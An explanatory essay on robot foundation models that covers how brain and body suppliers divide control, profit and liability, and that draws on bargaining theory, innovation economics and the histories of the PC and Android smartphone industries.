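# Robot brains and robot bodies: who holds the power and who is liable

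## Who supplies what in a robot, and what do control and liability mean?

A robot foundation model is a large AI model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its developers train it on many tasks, and often on many different machines, so that one model can drive robots from several manufacturers. The trade press calls such a model a robot brain. Teaching a robot a new task used to mean, in most cases, writing algorithms for one particular machine, collecting data for it and debugging it repeatedly, according to Li (2026) in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, a Chinese report on the industry.

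Some companies now sell a robot's brain, the model that controls it, separately from its body. *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (Popa, September 2026) reported that one such model was running on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies. A robot of this kind has at least two makers, who have to divide the profit. If the robot injures someone, a court, an insurer or a contract has to settle which of them pays.

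### The layers of a robot

The parts that make a joint move are at the bottom of the supply chain. An actuator combines a motor, a gearbox and usually a sensor that measures the joint's angle. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts for one humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, at about $30,000 to $150,000. It attributes 40 to 60 percent of that cost to actuators, another 10 to 20 percent to sensors and 10 to 15 percent to computing. A wheeled machine with one arm has far fewer joints, so its cost shares will differ.

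A few of these parts are hard to buy from anyone but the main suppliers. A small group of manufacturers makes the compact, precise gearboxes that humanoid joints need, and China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which strong motors depend on. Other parts have more sources. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share at 40 percent for precision bearings and 30 percent for driver boards and power electronics.

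The body maker turns these parts into a machine that can stand, roll or reach, and it normally supplies the low-level software that drives the motors. Ready-made actuators rarely fit. McKinsey notes that humanoid makers have no equivalent of an engine supplier, so most design their own actuators or heavily rework the ones they buy.

For the onboard computer, most humanoid makers combine a general AI module, typically from Nvidia, with car-grade microcontrollers and industrial motor controllers from other vendors. None of these suppliers designed its product for humanoids. Robots have no standard, safety-certified equivalent of a car's engine control unit, so each body maker has to work out how to coordinate 20 to 40 actuators and what should happen when one fails.

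The robot foundation model runs on that computer or on a server elsewhere. It comes from the model provider, which may never have seen the robot. The model and the robot exchange only a few kinds of data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (a developer's short data sheet for a model), lists text, images and the robot's joint readings as inputs, and numbers as the output. The developer tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the card excludes the risks of mobile robots from its scope.

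The integrator fits the robot, its tools and its software to a particular workplace and task. With a foundation model, much of this work is fine-tuning, which means further training on data from a particular robot or task. People demonstrate the task on the robot, and the integrator trains the model on the recordings, tests it and uses the failures to decide what to record next. The operator, the business or person that puts the robot to use, decides where it works, how close people stand to it and when to have it serviced.

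One company can fill several of these roles. Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplies models but builds no robots, describes two customers that build robots, fine-tune its models for them, and operate the robots in a laundromat and in warehouses, with remote staff who step in when the model fails. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026) reports that several robot makers, including Agility Robotics, now also sell other companies the software they wrote for their own robots.

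### From camera image to movement

A warehouse robot told to move a crate from a conveyor to a shelf works in a loop, which *rMuscle* (2026) divides into observing, inferring and executing. The robot collects camera images, the text of the instruction and its current joint angles. The model uses these to compute a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, takes new images and begins again. In the *rMuscle* experiments, a task typically took 4 to 40 rounds.

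Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes a design in which one part of the model encodes the images and the instruction, and another part, the action expert, predicts the next sequence of movements, called an action chunk. In the paper's example, a chunk holds ten actions. The robot executes five of them, then switches to a newer chunk and discards the other five.

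Chunks exist because the model is slow. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, give 50 to 300 milliseconds for a single computation, while the motor controllers need a new target at least 50 times a second. A chunk that covers half a second to two seconds of movement supplies the targets between computations. However, the model cannot react to anything that happens while the robot is executing actions from a chunk. If a crate starts to slip at the beginning of a one-second stretch, nearly a second passes before the model can respond, and a person can walk more than a metre in that time. Executing fewer actions from each chunk shortens the delay, but *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out that it also requires more frequent computation and makes the motion less smooth.

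When the model runs on a remote server, the server has to send every chunk to the robot as a message, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026). A program on the robot then executes it. The connection is therefore another possible point of failure.

A chunk nearly always consists of positions: the angle each joint should reach, or the place where the hand should be. The motor controller, which belongs to the body, turns each position into force. Up to a thousand times a second it compares the target with the actual state of the joint and computes a torque, or turning force:

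torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) + Kd × (target speed − actual speed)

Engineers call Kp and Kd the gains, and they usually fix both in advance. For illustration, suppose Kp is 200 newton-metres per radian and the speed term is ignored. If an obstacle holds the joint 0.1 radian short of its target, the motor pushes with 20 newton-metres. If the target moves on until the gap is 0.3 radian, the motor pushes with 60. The controller can't distinguish a shelf that the robot should press against from a hand that it should not, so in both cases it pushes, Zhang and Deng write, "until something yields or a limit trips."

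The model has no information about this conversion. The same target can produce a gentle push on one robot and a hard push on another with higher gains. The force on a trapped hand thus depends on both the target, which comes from the model provider, and the gains, which normally come from the body maker, and neither is dangerous by itself.

The last element is the safety controller, which is separate, simpler hardware and software that limits speed or force, or stops the robot, whatever the model commands. It either acts between the model's commands and the motors or cuts power to the motors. Researchers are working on more elaborate filters that also act between the model and the motors. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) passes a possibly unsafe command through two stages. The first computes a safe path, and the second corrects the velocity in real time before the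 robot's low-level controller follows it. The mathematical guarantee assumes that this controller tracks the corrected command accurately. A related filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) protects only the end of the arm, so the elbow and upper arm still sometimes hit things. Its protection is also limited by the quality of the camera data on the obstacles.

Google's reasoning model for robots can also bring a machine to a safe stop when someone comes too close, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. This is useful, but it works only if the model detects the person, so it can't replace a device that works independently of the model. Google DeepMind itself recommends hardware-specific safety mechanisms underneath its model. Someone who knows the hardware has to supply them, usually the body maker or the integrator.

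Limits on speed and force also do not prevent some accidents. For example, a gripper can stay within those limits but open at the wrong moment and drop what it is holding.

### How a model reaches a robot

A model provider can publish open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Physical Intelligence (2025) did this with its first general model, π0. In the company's own experiments, 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune π0 to a variety of tasks, but the company warned that the model might not work on other people's robots. Once a customer has a copy, the provider has no technical means of changing it or taking it back.

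With paid access over a network, the customer sends data and receives movements, while the model stays with the provider. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a trial service of this kind. Customers upload recordings from their robots, fine-tune a model on the provider's computers and run the result from the provider's servers. One robot builder had its machine deburring parts (smoothing their rough edges) after four days of using the service. Some early users had trouble with their network connections. The company presents rapid updates to the underlying models as an advantage. They often are, but they also let the provider change a robot's behaviour without touching the robot.

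Prices for such access are not yet settled. Li reports that a second provider, Dream Labs, charges by the robot's working time. Physical Intelligence had published no prices by late October, according to 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese report on the launch. The report adds that many industrial and government customers want the model installed on their own premises because their data is not allowed to leave the site.

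The body maker can also install a copy of the model at the factory and pay a fee for each robot. The nearest working example involves navigation software, a narrower product than a foundation model. Robotics 24/7's *Brain Corp and Tennant Company announce exclusive technology agreement* describes how Tennant, a cleaning-machine maker, sells floor-cleaning robots and Brain Corp's software as a single package. Robotics 24/7's *Tennant Company and Brain Corp accelerate robotic cleaning innovation* shows that the arrangement continues with a new sweeper in 2026. *OEM Royalties for Robot Intelligence*, from the company-research site Sacra, suggests that Physical Intelligence could do the same, since robot makers choose their computers, software and safety systems together at the design stage. That is a forecast, but models that run without a connection already exist. Parada writes that Google's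 on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, although only early-access partners can use it. Whether the provider can still update an installed copy depends on the contract and on whether the robot ever goes online.

Finally, a customer can buy a finished robot from a company that trains its own model. Tesla, the best-known case, adapted the computer from its cars for its humanoid and combined the model, motor control and safety logic in one system. McKinsey doubts that many other humanoid makers have the scale or chip expertise to do the same.

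### Control, bargaining power and liability

Here, control means the practical ability to change, limit, update, observe or stop what a robot does. Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of the joint profit because the other side has worse alternatives. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. These are often split between companies.

A hotel, for example, might have a floor-cleaning robot. A software company can change overnight how the robot drives, or switch it off, so that company has control. Only one manufacturer makes the gearbox that the wheels need, and the body maker would need a year to redesign the drive. The gearbox manufacturer can therefore raise its price, although it cannot observe or stop any of the robots. If the robot runs into a guest and local law makes the body maker pay, the body maker is liable for a movement that it did not choose and cannot prevent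 from happening again.

An injured person can usually rely on one of two legal grounds, negligence or strict product liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the victim has to show what the firm did carelessly. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must compensate for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, though the victim generally still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

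Whoever pays the victim may then try to pass the cost on. Recourse is the right to recover some or all of that money from another responsible party. An indemnity is a contractual promise to bear another party's losses from specified claims, and it is worth only as much as the firm that gave it can pay.

It is uncertain how these rules apply to highly autonomous robots. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and called for clearer liability frameworks. In the meantime, companies write their own terms. Boston Dynamics' *Spot terms and conditions of lease* (2023), for a four-legged robot, require customers to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the applicable safety requirements, before using the robot's arm. Customers who buy access to the individual joints also acknowledge that programming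 at this level may make the robot behave unexpectedly. Many outside models issue their commands at this level. According to 钛媒体, if a model provider offers only logs and test results, and takes no part in acceptance tests, in restoring an earlier version or in compensation, the customer has no contractual promise to rely on when a task goes wrong.

### The crate accident

In an invented example, a warehouse company (the operator) uses a robot to move crates from a conveyor to a shelf. To set it up, an integrator bought the body from a body maker, licensed a robot foundation model from a model provider and fine-tuned the model on recordings from the warehouse. The model runs on the provider's servers. The body contains a safety controller that limits the arm's speed and force because people work in the same aisle.

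One night the model provider replaces the underlying model with a newer version and carries the integrator's fine-tuning over to it. Nobody tests the new version in the warehouse, as the integrator had done with the old one. The next morning the robot lifts a crate and, on the way to the shelf, drops it on a worker's foot, breaking two bones. The safety controller did not act because the arm never exceeded its limits.

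Nobody knows at first why the crate fell. The new version of the model may have planned a looser grip. The integrator's recordings may have contained only light crates, in which case the old version might have dropped this one too. The gripper may have had a faulty sensor when it left the body maker's factory. Or the operator may have overfilled the crate and let people walk too close to the shelf. Each explanation implicates a different firm, and more than one can be true.

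## What decides which supplier keeps the profit?

The suppliers of the crate robot had to agree on how to divide the money long before the crate fell. The warehouse company pays for a working robot, and the model provider and the body maker split the joint profit that remains after costs (we leave out the integrator here for simplicity). Each side's share depends largely on how well it could do without the other. Bargaining theory has a formula for calculating these shares, and several theories of innovation offer possible explanations for why one supplier becomes harder to replace than another.

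### Dividing $20,000 a year

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, a paper from 1950, derived the outcome of a two-sided bargain from a few general assumptions. One is that the two sides leave no money unclaimed. Another is that sides in identical positions get identical shares. The resulting division maximises the product of the two sides' gains, counting each gain from what that side would earn if the talks failed. For two companies dividing a sum of money, each gets what it could earn elsewhere plus half of the remaining gap:

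model provider's share = M + (J − M − B) / 2

body maker's share = B + (J − M − B) / 2

J is the joint profit, M is what the model provider could earn without this body maker, and B is what the body maker could earn without this model provider.

Suppose a robot earns its model provider and body maker a joint profit of $20,000 a year. Only one model can do the job, but many firms make near-identical bodies, and using the next-best body would reduce the joint profit to $19,000. The other body makers compete and would accept almost nothing, so the model provider could keep about $19,000 by switching to one of them. The body maker has no other model to use and would earn nothing without this provider. They split the $1,000 they gain by working together equally, so the model provider gets $19,500 and the body maker gets $500.

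With many near-equal models and one superior body, the figures reverse. If neither side can replace the other, both alternatives are worth nothing and each gets $10,000.

Negotiating skill matters much less than these alternatives. In the first case, a body maker that bargained hard enough to win 80 percent of the gap would get $800 instead of $500. But a second model that worked almost as well would be worth thousands of dollars a year to the same company.

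When both the model and the body have rivals, the operator keeps most of the money. Suppose the best model is worth $3,000 a year more than the next one, and the best body $1,000 more. If either supplier charges a premium larger than its advantage, the operator will switch to a rival. The two suppliers therefore earn about $4,000 together, and the operator keeps the other $16,000 through lower prices.

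If this arithmetic is right about robots, fees should fall as the alternatives improve. A body maker that gets a second model working should soon pay less for the first, even if it never switches.

### Complementary assets

In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why companies that invent something often earn little from it. His answer centres on complementary assets, which are the other things needed to sell an invention, such as factories, sales channels and repair services.

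Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, tells the story of EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so customers needed training, support and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. EMI had lost the lead by 1978. A year later its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

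Who keeps the profit depends on how easily others can copy the invention and how closely the complementary assets are tied to it. Generic assets, such as most of the machinery for making running shoes, need no tailoring to the invention. With specialised assets, either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention. With cospecialised assets, each depends on the other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it. An inventor whose product is hard to copy and needs only generic assets can license the invention and keep most of the profit. If copying is easy and another firm has a monopoly on a specialised asset, that firm could in principle take all the profit.

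Teece's example of strong protection is the chemical catalyst. A licensee can analyse a catalyst and still not know how to make it, so it depends on the inventor for supplies and may have to close its plant if it breaks the contract. A customer using a robot foundation model that runs only on the provider's servers is in much the same position. Open weights give the provider close to the weakest protection, because customers can run the model themselves.

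On this theory, model providers should do well if rivals need years to match their models while many firms can build, install and repair robots. Body makers or integrators should do well if good models become common and only a few firms can manufacture and service robots at scale. Early prices may be a poor guide to which of these is happening. Teece argues that complementary assets matter little while companies are still competing over the basic design and selling in small volumes, but become critical once one design has become standard and competition turns to price.

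### Modular design

Whether a body is generic depends partly on how engineers divide the robot into parts. In a modular design, they can change one part without redesigning the others, as long as each part fits an agreed interface. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School developed the economics of this idea in their book *Design Rules*. They treat each module as an option, because its designers can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

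An example shows why the option is valuable. Suppose a company tries a new model and a new body, and each has an even chance of raising or lowering annual profit by $2,000. If the two work only as a pair, the company has to accept or reject them together. The pair has a one-in-four chance of adding $4,000 and otherwise brings no gain, so trying it is worth $1,000 on average. If the company can judge the parts separately, each is worth $1,000 on average, for a total of $2,000. According to The Innovation Show's notes on an interview with Baldwin, somebody will capture this value, but it may not be the firm that created the modules.

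*Architectural Innovation and Dynamic Competition* (2006), also by Baldwin and Clark, describes one way a firm can try to keep the profit, which is to make the bottleneck modules in-house and outsource the rest. The firm then needs less capital than its rivals. If it earns $10 million on $50 million of capital while a rival earns $10 million on $100 million, it can cut prices until the rival no longer covers the cost of its capital. Baldwin and Clark use their model to explain how Sun Microsystems did this to Apollo Computer in the 1980s. An AI model provider that owns no factories might do the same to a company that builds everything itself, if the AI model is the bottleneck.

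Modularity can also weaken the firm that introduces it. Pil and Cohen's *Modularity* proposes that simpler links between a product's design and its performance make the product easier to imitate, although they also speed up the search for improvements.

It is unclear whether robots are modular enough for the brain and body to come from separate suppliers. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* lists three conditions for a working interface. Both sides must know which attributes matter, they must be able to measure them, and neither part can affect the other unpredictably. The joint positions a model sends are easy to specify and measure. The resulting force is harder to predict because it also depends on the body's controller gains. The interface may therefore work for carrying boxes long before it works for tasks that involve pressing, fitting or touching people.

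Some of the missing knowledge may not be written down anywhere. In the interview, Baldwin recalls the Chevrolet Vega, which American engineers designed when their industry moved from large cars to small ones. Their decades of unwritten experience in fitting parts together no longer applied, and the car shook until its fasteners sheared off. If robots are modular in the sense these theories require, a body maker should be able to replace one model with another without calling in the engineers who fitted the first. Measurements would show how much work the replacement takes in practice.

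### Profit at the next layer

Clayton Christensen, also of Harvard Business School, tried to predict when products become modular and who profits. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), he said that when a product is not yet good enough for its customers, its engineers have to design all the parts together, because a standard interface would take away freedom they need. The company that designs the whole system then earns most of the profit. By Christensen's figures, IBM once had 70 percent of the computer market and 95 percent of the industry's profit, while its suppliers earned almost nothing.

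Eventually the product becomes better than most customers need. They start to care more about speed, choice and price, and manufacturers respond with modular designs. Any assembler can now buy the same parts as its competitors, so assembly stops being profitable. The profit moves to the parts that still limit performance. Christensen's formal version, quoted from his 2003 book in Stratechery's *Netflix and the Conservation of Attractive Profits*, is that when profit disappears at one stage, a new opportunity "will usually emerge at an adjacent stage."

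The theory also covers which product has to adapt to the other. A software company can't ask Microsoft to change a few lines of Windows to make its program run better, so it has to adapt the program to Windows. But Christensen expected that the chip in the BlackBerry, an early handheld email device, would have to adapt to the device, because the device was not yet good enough.

Under this theory, the supplier that profits most from robots changes over time. While customers still want much better reliability, companies that design brain and body together, as Tesla does, should earn the most. If bodies become good enough and interchangeable before models do, the profit should move to the model. If models get there first, it should move to the body or to services such as maintenance and remote assistance. One sign of where the profit is moving is which side adapts to the other. Model providers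 may retrain their models for every new robot, or body makers may change their cameras and joints to suit a popular model.

The weak point is the phrase "not good enough", because an analyst who identifies the inadequate layer only after seeing who made money can never be wrong. Christensen did predict in the same talk that profit in the car industry would move from the car makers to the suppliers of large subsystems. But Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) found that the car makers largely kept their position, partly by acting as guarantors of quality.

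### Investing first, buying twice and keeping the data

All these theories compare alternatives at one moment, but a company's own spending can make its alternatives worse. Suppose a body maker has to spend $12,000 per robot for each year of service to adapt the robot's hand and sensors to one model, and the work is useless with any other. The robot brings in $20,000 a year before this cost, so the body maker and the model maker would together gain $8,000. But if they have not agreed on a price beforehand, they negotiate after the body maker has spent the money. Neither can replace the other by then, so they split the $20,000 equally, and the body maker loses $2,000. A body maker that expects this will not adapt its robot.

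Economists call this hold-up. It can equally hurt a model provider that spends months fitting its model to an unusual robot. Teece describes one remedy, a purchase guarantee. When Apple wanted Canon to help develop a laser printer, it first contracted to pay for a certain number of Canon's copier engines, taking on much of the risk. Such contracts are hard to write while the design is still changing. If hold-up is a serious problem in robotics, purchase guarantees, exclusive deals and mergers should be most common where adaptation is most expensive.

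An uneven split can discourage investment even if neither side later demands a larger share. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which a developer pays to build a general-purpose AI, and specialists then decide how much to spend on adapting it to their own fields. Each side receives a share of the revenue and covers its own costs. A body maker with a 10 percent share would not spend $1,000 on fine-tuning that adds $5,000 of revenue, because it would get back only $500. A model provider that wants its partners to invest therefore has a reason to offer them a larger share than it has to. The developer in this model can also bargain separately with each specialist, so two body makers may pay very different prices for the same robot brain.

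A buyer can protect itself by keeping several suppliers. In the earlier example, the body maker and the model provider cannot replace each other and get $10,000 each. If the body maker prepares a second model that would yield a joint profit of $16,000, and its provider would accept almost nothing to win the business, the body maker's share rises to $18,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $8,000 a year per robot for that alternative, including the cost of testing everything twice. *Statement for Promotional Review* (Jacobides, 2018), a summary of the author's own research, describes a model of such purchasing in which three to five suppliers is usually best when a contract cannot fully specify what the buyer wants. The buyer keeps most of the gain but leaves the suppliers enough to make losing the contract painful. This approach suits robot brains because careful behaviour near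 people is difficult to specify in advance.

Data from working robots could undermine this protection. A robot records images, movements and failures that are useful for training. If the recordings go to the model provider, every robot improves the model, the better model attracts more customers, and their robots send back more recordings. A later rival with an equally good design would struggle to catch up. In a market with one superior body, if switching to the next-best model would cost the pair $1,000 a year, the model provider gets only half of that, $500. If its data advantage widens the difference to $8,000, it gets $4,000.

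The argument depends on four conditions. The provider must have the right to use one customer's recordings to improve a model it sells to others. Industrial customers that keep their data on site will contribute nothing. What the model learns on one body must help it on another. Additional recordings must keep improving the model after the first few thousand hours, and rivals must be unable to get equivalent data from simulation or paid demonstrators. If all four hold, the provider with the largest fleet should pull further ahead as the fleet grows, including on tasks and at sites that are new to everyone.

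A contract can also give the recordings to the body maker, which could then use them to train its own model or to help a second provider catch up. The clause on data may therefore eventually matter more than the licence fee.

### When the bottleneck moves

Profit is therefore most likely to go to the supplier of the bottleneck, the part that is hardest to replace. *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks* (Hannah and Eisenhardt, 2016) studies technical bottlenecks, which are components that hold back a whole system because they are scarce or not good enough. In robots, for example, precision gearboxes are scarce and the models are not good enough. But if a dozen firms sell equally weak batteries, none of them can charge much, even if batteries hold back every robot. A better test is to imagine replacing each supplier with its nearest rival and see which replacement reduces the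 joint profit most.

The main objection is that the answer changes over time. Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, accepts that bottlenecks first arise as technical problems. Engineers work hardest on those problems, and once many firms have solved one, the part involved no longer earns anyone much profit and a different part becomes the constraint.

Firms also move bottlenecks deliberately. Michael Jacobides, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier made this the centre of their 2006 theory, which revises Teece's. Teece's inventor looks for the best position in an existing industry. In their account, as Jacobides summarises it, a firm can change who does what. It encourages many companies to enter the neighbouring layers and so becomes the one firm they all need. *Competition in Modular Clusters* (2007) helps to explain why this is profitable. The price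 of one component affects demand for the whole system, so cheaper bodies increase demand for robots and for the models that run them. A model provider therefore has reason to publish a body design that any factory can build, and a body maker has reason to support open weights. If the theory is right about robots, companies should be doing such things before the profits shift.

They may not succeed. Jacobides and Tae, in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, used stock market values to trace profit through the American computer industry. They found that unusually powerful firms, or "kingpins", helped turn their own layer into the bottleneck by dominating research and steering technical standards. This evidence is exploratory and comes from one industry. Jacobides found that local regulations and standards preserve large differences between countries in how construction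 and mortgage banking are organised. A rule on who must certify a robot could have a similar effect.

None of these theories can therefore identify a permanent winner, and even a good analyst can mistake a temporary position for a lasting one. In the 1980s Teece argued that the IBM personal computer, an ordinary machine, succeeded because of complementary assets, namely IBM's reputation, its distribution and outside software. He saw that compatible machines were already taking sales from IBM, but thought the company's return must still have been attractive. By 2004 Christensen was using the same computer as a warning. IBM had kept the design and assembly but left the processor to Intel and the operating system to Microsoft, and the profit went to those two suppliers.

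## What did phones and personal computers show?

IBM normally designed its own computers down to the chips. But it wanted its personal computer ready within about a year, so it bought most of the parts from other companies, including the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. The computer went on sale in August 1981. Microsoft, then a small firm, had bought the core of the operating system from another company, and its contract with IBM left it free to license the same system to IBM's competitors.

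IBM did own one important part, the BIOS, a small program on a chip that connects the operating system to the hardware. Compaq's engineers wrote a substitute without copying IBM's code, and Compaq began selling a compatible computer in 1983. Phoenix Technologies soon offered a similar program to anyone who wanted to build a PC. Customers could then buy PCs from companies other than IBM, but they still needed Microsoft's operating system.

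IBM had tried to avoid depending on Intel alone for processors by insisting on a second manufacturer, AMD. This worked for the early chips, but Intel refused to share the design of its 386, introduced in 1985, and AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. In 1987 IBM released new machines whose internal connections competitors could copy only under licence. Most competitors kept to the old design. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

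In 1999, according to the companies' accounts, Compaq, by then the largest PC maker, earned $569 million on sales of $38.5 billion, or about 1.5 percent. Intel's profit was 25 percent of sales and Microsoft's was 39 percent. The comparison is rough because all three also sold other things. Intel made hardware, so the PC is weak evidence that software as such wins. Microsoft and Intel each sold a part that every PC maker needed and could not easily get elsewhere.

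Microsoft also used its contracts to make switching unattractive. Many PC makers paid it a fee for every computer they shipped, even one with a rival operating system, until a 1994 settlement with the US Justice Department ended the practice.

### How Google controlled a free system

Google went further and gave its operating system away. In 2005, it bought the company that had developed Android. It publishes the source code of each new version, which anyone may download and alter. An altered version is called a fork. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), about 80 percent of smart mobile devices ran Android by July 2018.

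The free code covers only the basic features. Phone makers need a separate licence for Google's own apps, including the Play Store, where most users get all their other apps. From 2011 at the latest, a phone maker that wanted the Play Store had to pre-install Google's search app, and from 2012 also its Chrome browser. It also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Separately, Google gave some manufacturers and network operators a share of its advertising revenue if they did not pre-install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

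The ban on unapproved versions of Android was probably the most effective of these terms. Such a version, or fork, would have been the obvious alternative to Google's software, but a phone maker that used one on even a single model could not keep Google's apps on its others. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone that used Alibaba's operating system, which Google regarded as an incompatible version of Android. Alibaba said that Google had threatened to stop working with Acer.

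Google could impose these terms because phone makers needed the Play Store. Buyers want a phone with many apps, and developers write apps for the phones that have many buyers, so a new store starts with neither apps nor buyers. Google's store does not operate in China, where phone makers run their own, so Google can't require phone makers there to accept the terms in exchange for the store. The European Commission left China out when it defined the market that Google dominated.

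The Commission opened its case in 2015, two years after a complaint from an industry association. In 2018 it found that Google had abused its dominant position to protect its search business, and fined it €4.343 billion. In 2022 the General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google replied that Android "has created more choice for everyone, not less", quoted in BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022). On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal, which ended the case.

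According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, *Google Android* (2026), users tend to stay with the apps they find on a new phone, and Google had not shown that the quality of its services or users' preferences alone explained their behaviour. The judges also accepted that the ban on unapproved versions of Android was liable to limit the market for them.

After the 2018 decision, Google began to offer its apps in Europe without search and Chrome, for a fee. The Verge obtained the price list and reported that the fee was as high as $40 a phone, and that Google might cover some or all of it for makers that installed search and Chrome anyway. Android had therefore never been entirely free, because in exchange makers had given Google's search engine the best place on the screen.

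### Who earns the money from phones

Apple, which makes both its phones and their operating system, earns most of the profit from selling smartphones. Counterpoint Research estimated that Apple earned 85 percent of the industry's operating profit and 48 percent of industry revenue in 2022 (Savov, *Apple once again dominates smartphone profit, collects record 85% share*). Peters (2018), in *With 12% market share, Apple took 62% of global cellphone profits*, reports an estimate that Apple took 62 percent of profits in the second quarter of 2018 and Samsung took 17 percent. Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi together had less than a third of Apple's share, and more than 600 other brands shared less than 1 percent.

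Figures for a single quarter can be misleading, because Apple's profit depends on when a new iPhone comes out. Counterpoint Research's *Apple Captures 75% of Global Handset Market Operating Profit in Q2 2021* (2021) shows Apple's share of that profit rising from 51 to 86 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2020.

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just as lopsided. Matta reports in *50 Prozent Umsatz, aber nur 21 % der Auslieferungen* that Apple shipped 21 percent of the phones and earned 50 percent of the revenue. Samsung shipped slightly more phones, 22 percent, but earned only 19 percent of the revenue. Xiaomi shipped 12 percent of the phones and earned 6 percent of the revenue. The average wholesale price was $1,031 for an iPhone and $367 for a Samsung phone.

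Samsung made no profit on that revenue. Its mobile and network business lost 0.6 trillion won, about $450 million, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. Samsung does not publish a separate result for phones. Its mobile business had earned 3.6 trillion won a year earlier, according to 凤凰网 (2026), *三星三季度净利增逾5倍，手机业务亏损4亿美元*.

The main cause was the price of memory chips. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reports that memory costs had risen by nearly 300 percent in a year and made up over 65 percent of the cost of parts in cheap phones. Apple withstood this best. Ma's *Global Smartphone Gross Profit Tracker by Brand, Q2 2026* (2026) reports that every other major maker's gross margin fell in the second quarter. Samsung's own chip division, meanwhile, earned 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter. Demand from AI data centres had made an ordinary component scarce,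 so its supplier profited while the phone makers, which had no other source, paid more for it.

These figures partly support the common claim that the software layer wins. Android makers all use much the same system, so they compete largely on price and hardware, and most earn little, as bargaining theory predicts for interchangeable bodies. But Apple doesn't license its operating system to anyone, so its profit can't be credited to software alone. Counterpoint Research attributes Apple's high prices partly to its control over both hardware and software. The iPhone's success is better evidence for building brain and body together.

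The figures also omit Google, because they count only companies that sell phones. In January 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google, told a US court that Android, a free product, had brought Google about $22 billion in profit since its launch in 2008. Apple earned $8.5 billion from phones in the third quarter of 2016 alone, according to *Apple’s iPhone Has Set a New Profit Record* (Reisinger, 2016). At that rate, Apple would have matched Google's total in less than nine months.

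Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The payment was $20 billion in 2022, according to court documents from the American antitrust case over search. A company that controls access to wealthy customers can evidently charge even a software company as powerful as Google. Android makers also received a share of advertising revenue, but on Google's conditions.

### The Galaxy Note 7

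Samsung's worst phone accident was a series of battery fires that had little to do with this bargaining. The Galaxy Note 7 went on sale in August 2016, and within two weeks some phones had caught fire. On 2 September Samsung offered to replace all 2.5 million it had shipped. The batteries in the first phones to burn came from Samsung SDI, an affiliate. After investigating, Samsung reported in January 2017 that the battery's casing left too little room in one corner and bent the electrodes, which could cause a short circuit.

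Samsung had a second battery supplier, Amperex Technology, as prudent buyers do, and hurriedly increased its orders from that company for the replacement phones. Those batteries had a different fault. Welding had left sharp burrs that could pierce the insulation, and some batteries lacked a piece of insulating tape. The replacements also caught fire, and Samsung ended production in October.

Samsung put the damage at roughly 6 trillion won, more than $5 billion, including lost sales. According to Reisinger's figures, Apple earned 91 percent of the industry's profit in the quarter of the first recall, and three Chinese makers earned the rest. Samsung's head of mobile, Koh Dong-jin, accepted responsibility because Samsung had set the battery specifications and failed to find the faults before the launch. He said the company did not plan to sue the suppliers. Samsung also promised to compensate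 makers of other Note 7 parts for stock they could no longer sell.

Samsung, whose name was on the product, therefore paid most of the bill. The companies that made the faulty part did not, and neither did Google, although its licence conditions determined which software Samsung could sell on any of its phones. The case is only a partial test for robots, because Google's software did not cause the fires and a recall is different from a lawsuit by an injured customer. But it shows that a company can have great power over a product line without bearing the cost when a product fails.

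To stop people using the phones, Samsung sent out software that limited charging, and in December it prepared an update for American phones that would prevent charging altogether. Verizon, a mobile network, at first refused to distribute the update because customers travelling over the holidays might be left without a phone in an emergency. Verizon sent it in January. Samsung was paying for the recall, but for several weeks it could not switch off its own phones on Verizon's network.

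### How far the comparison holds for robots

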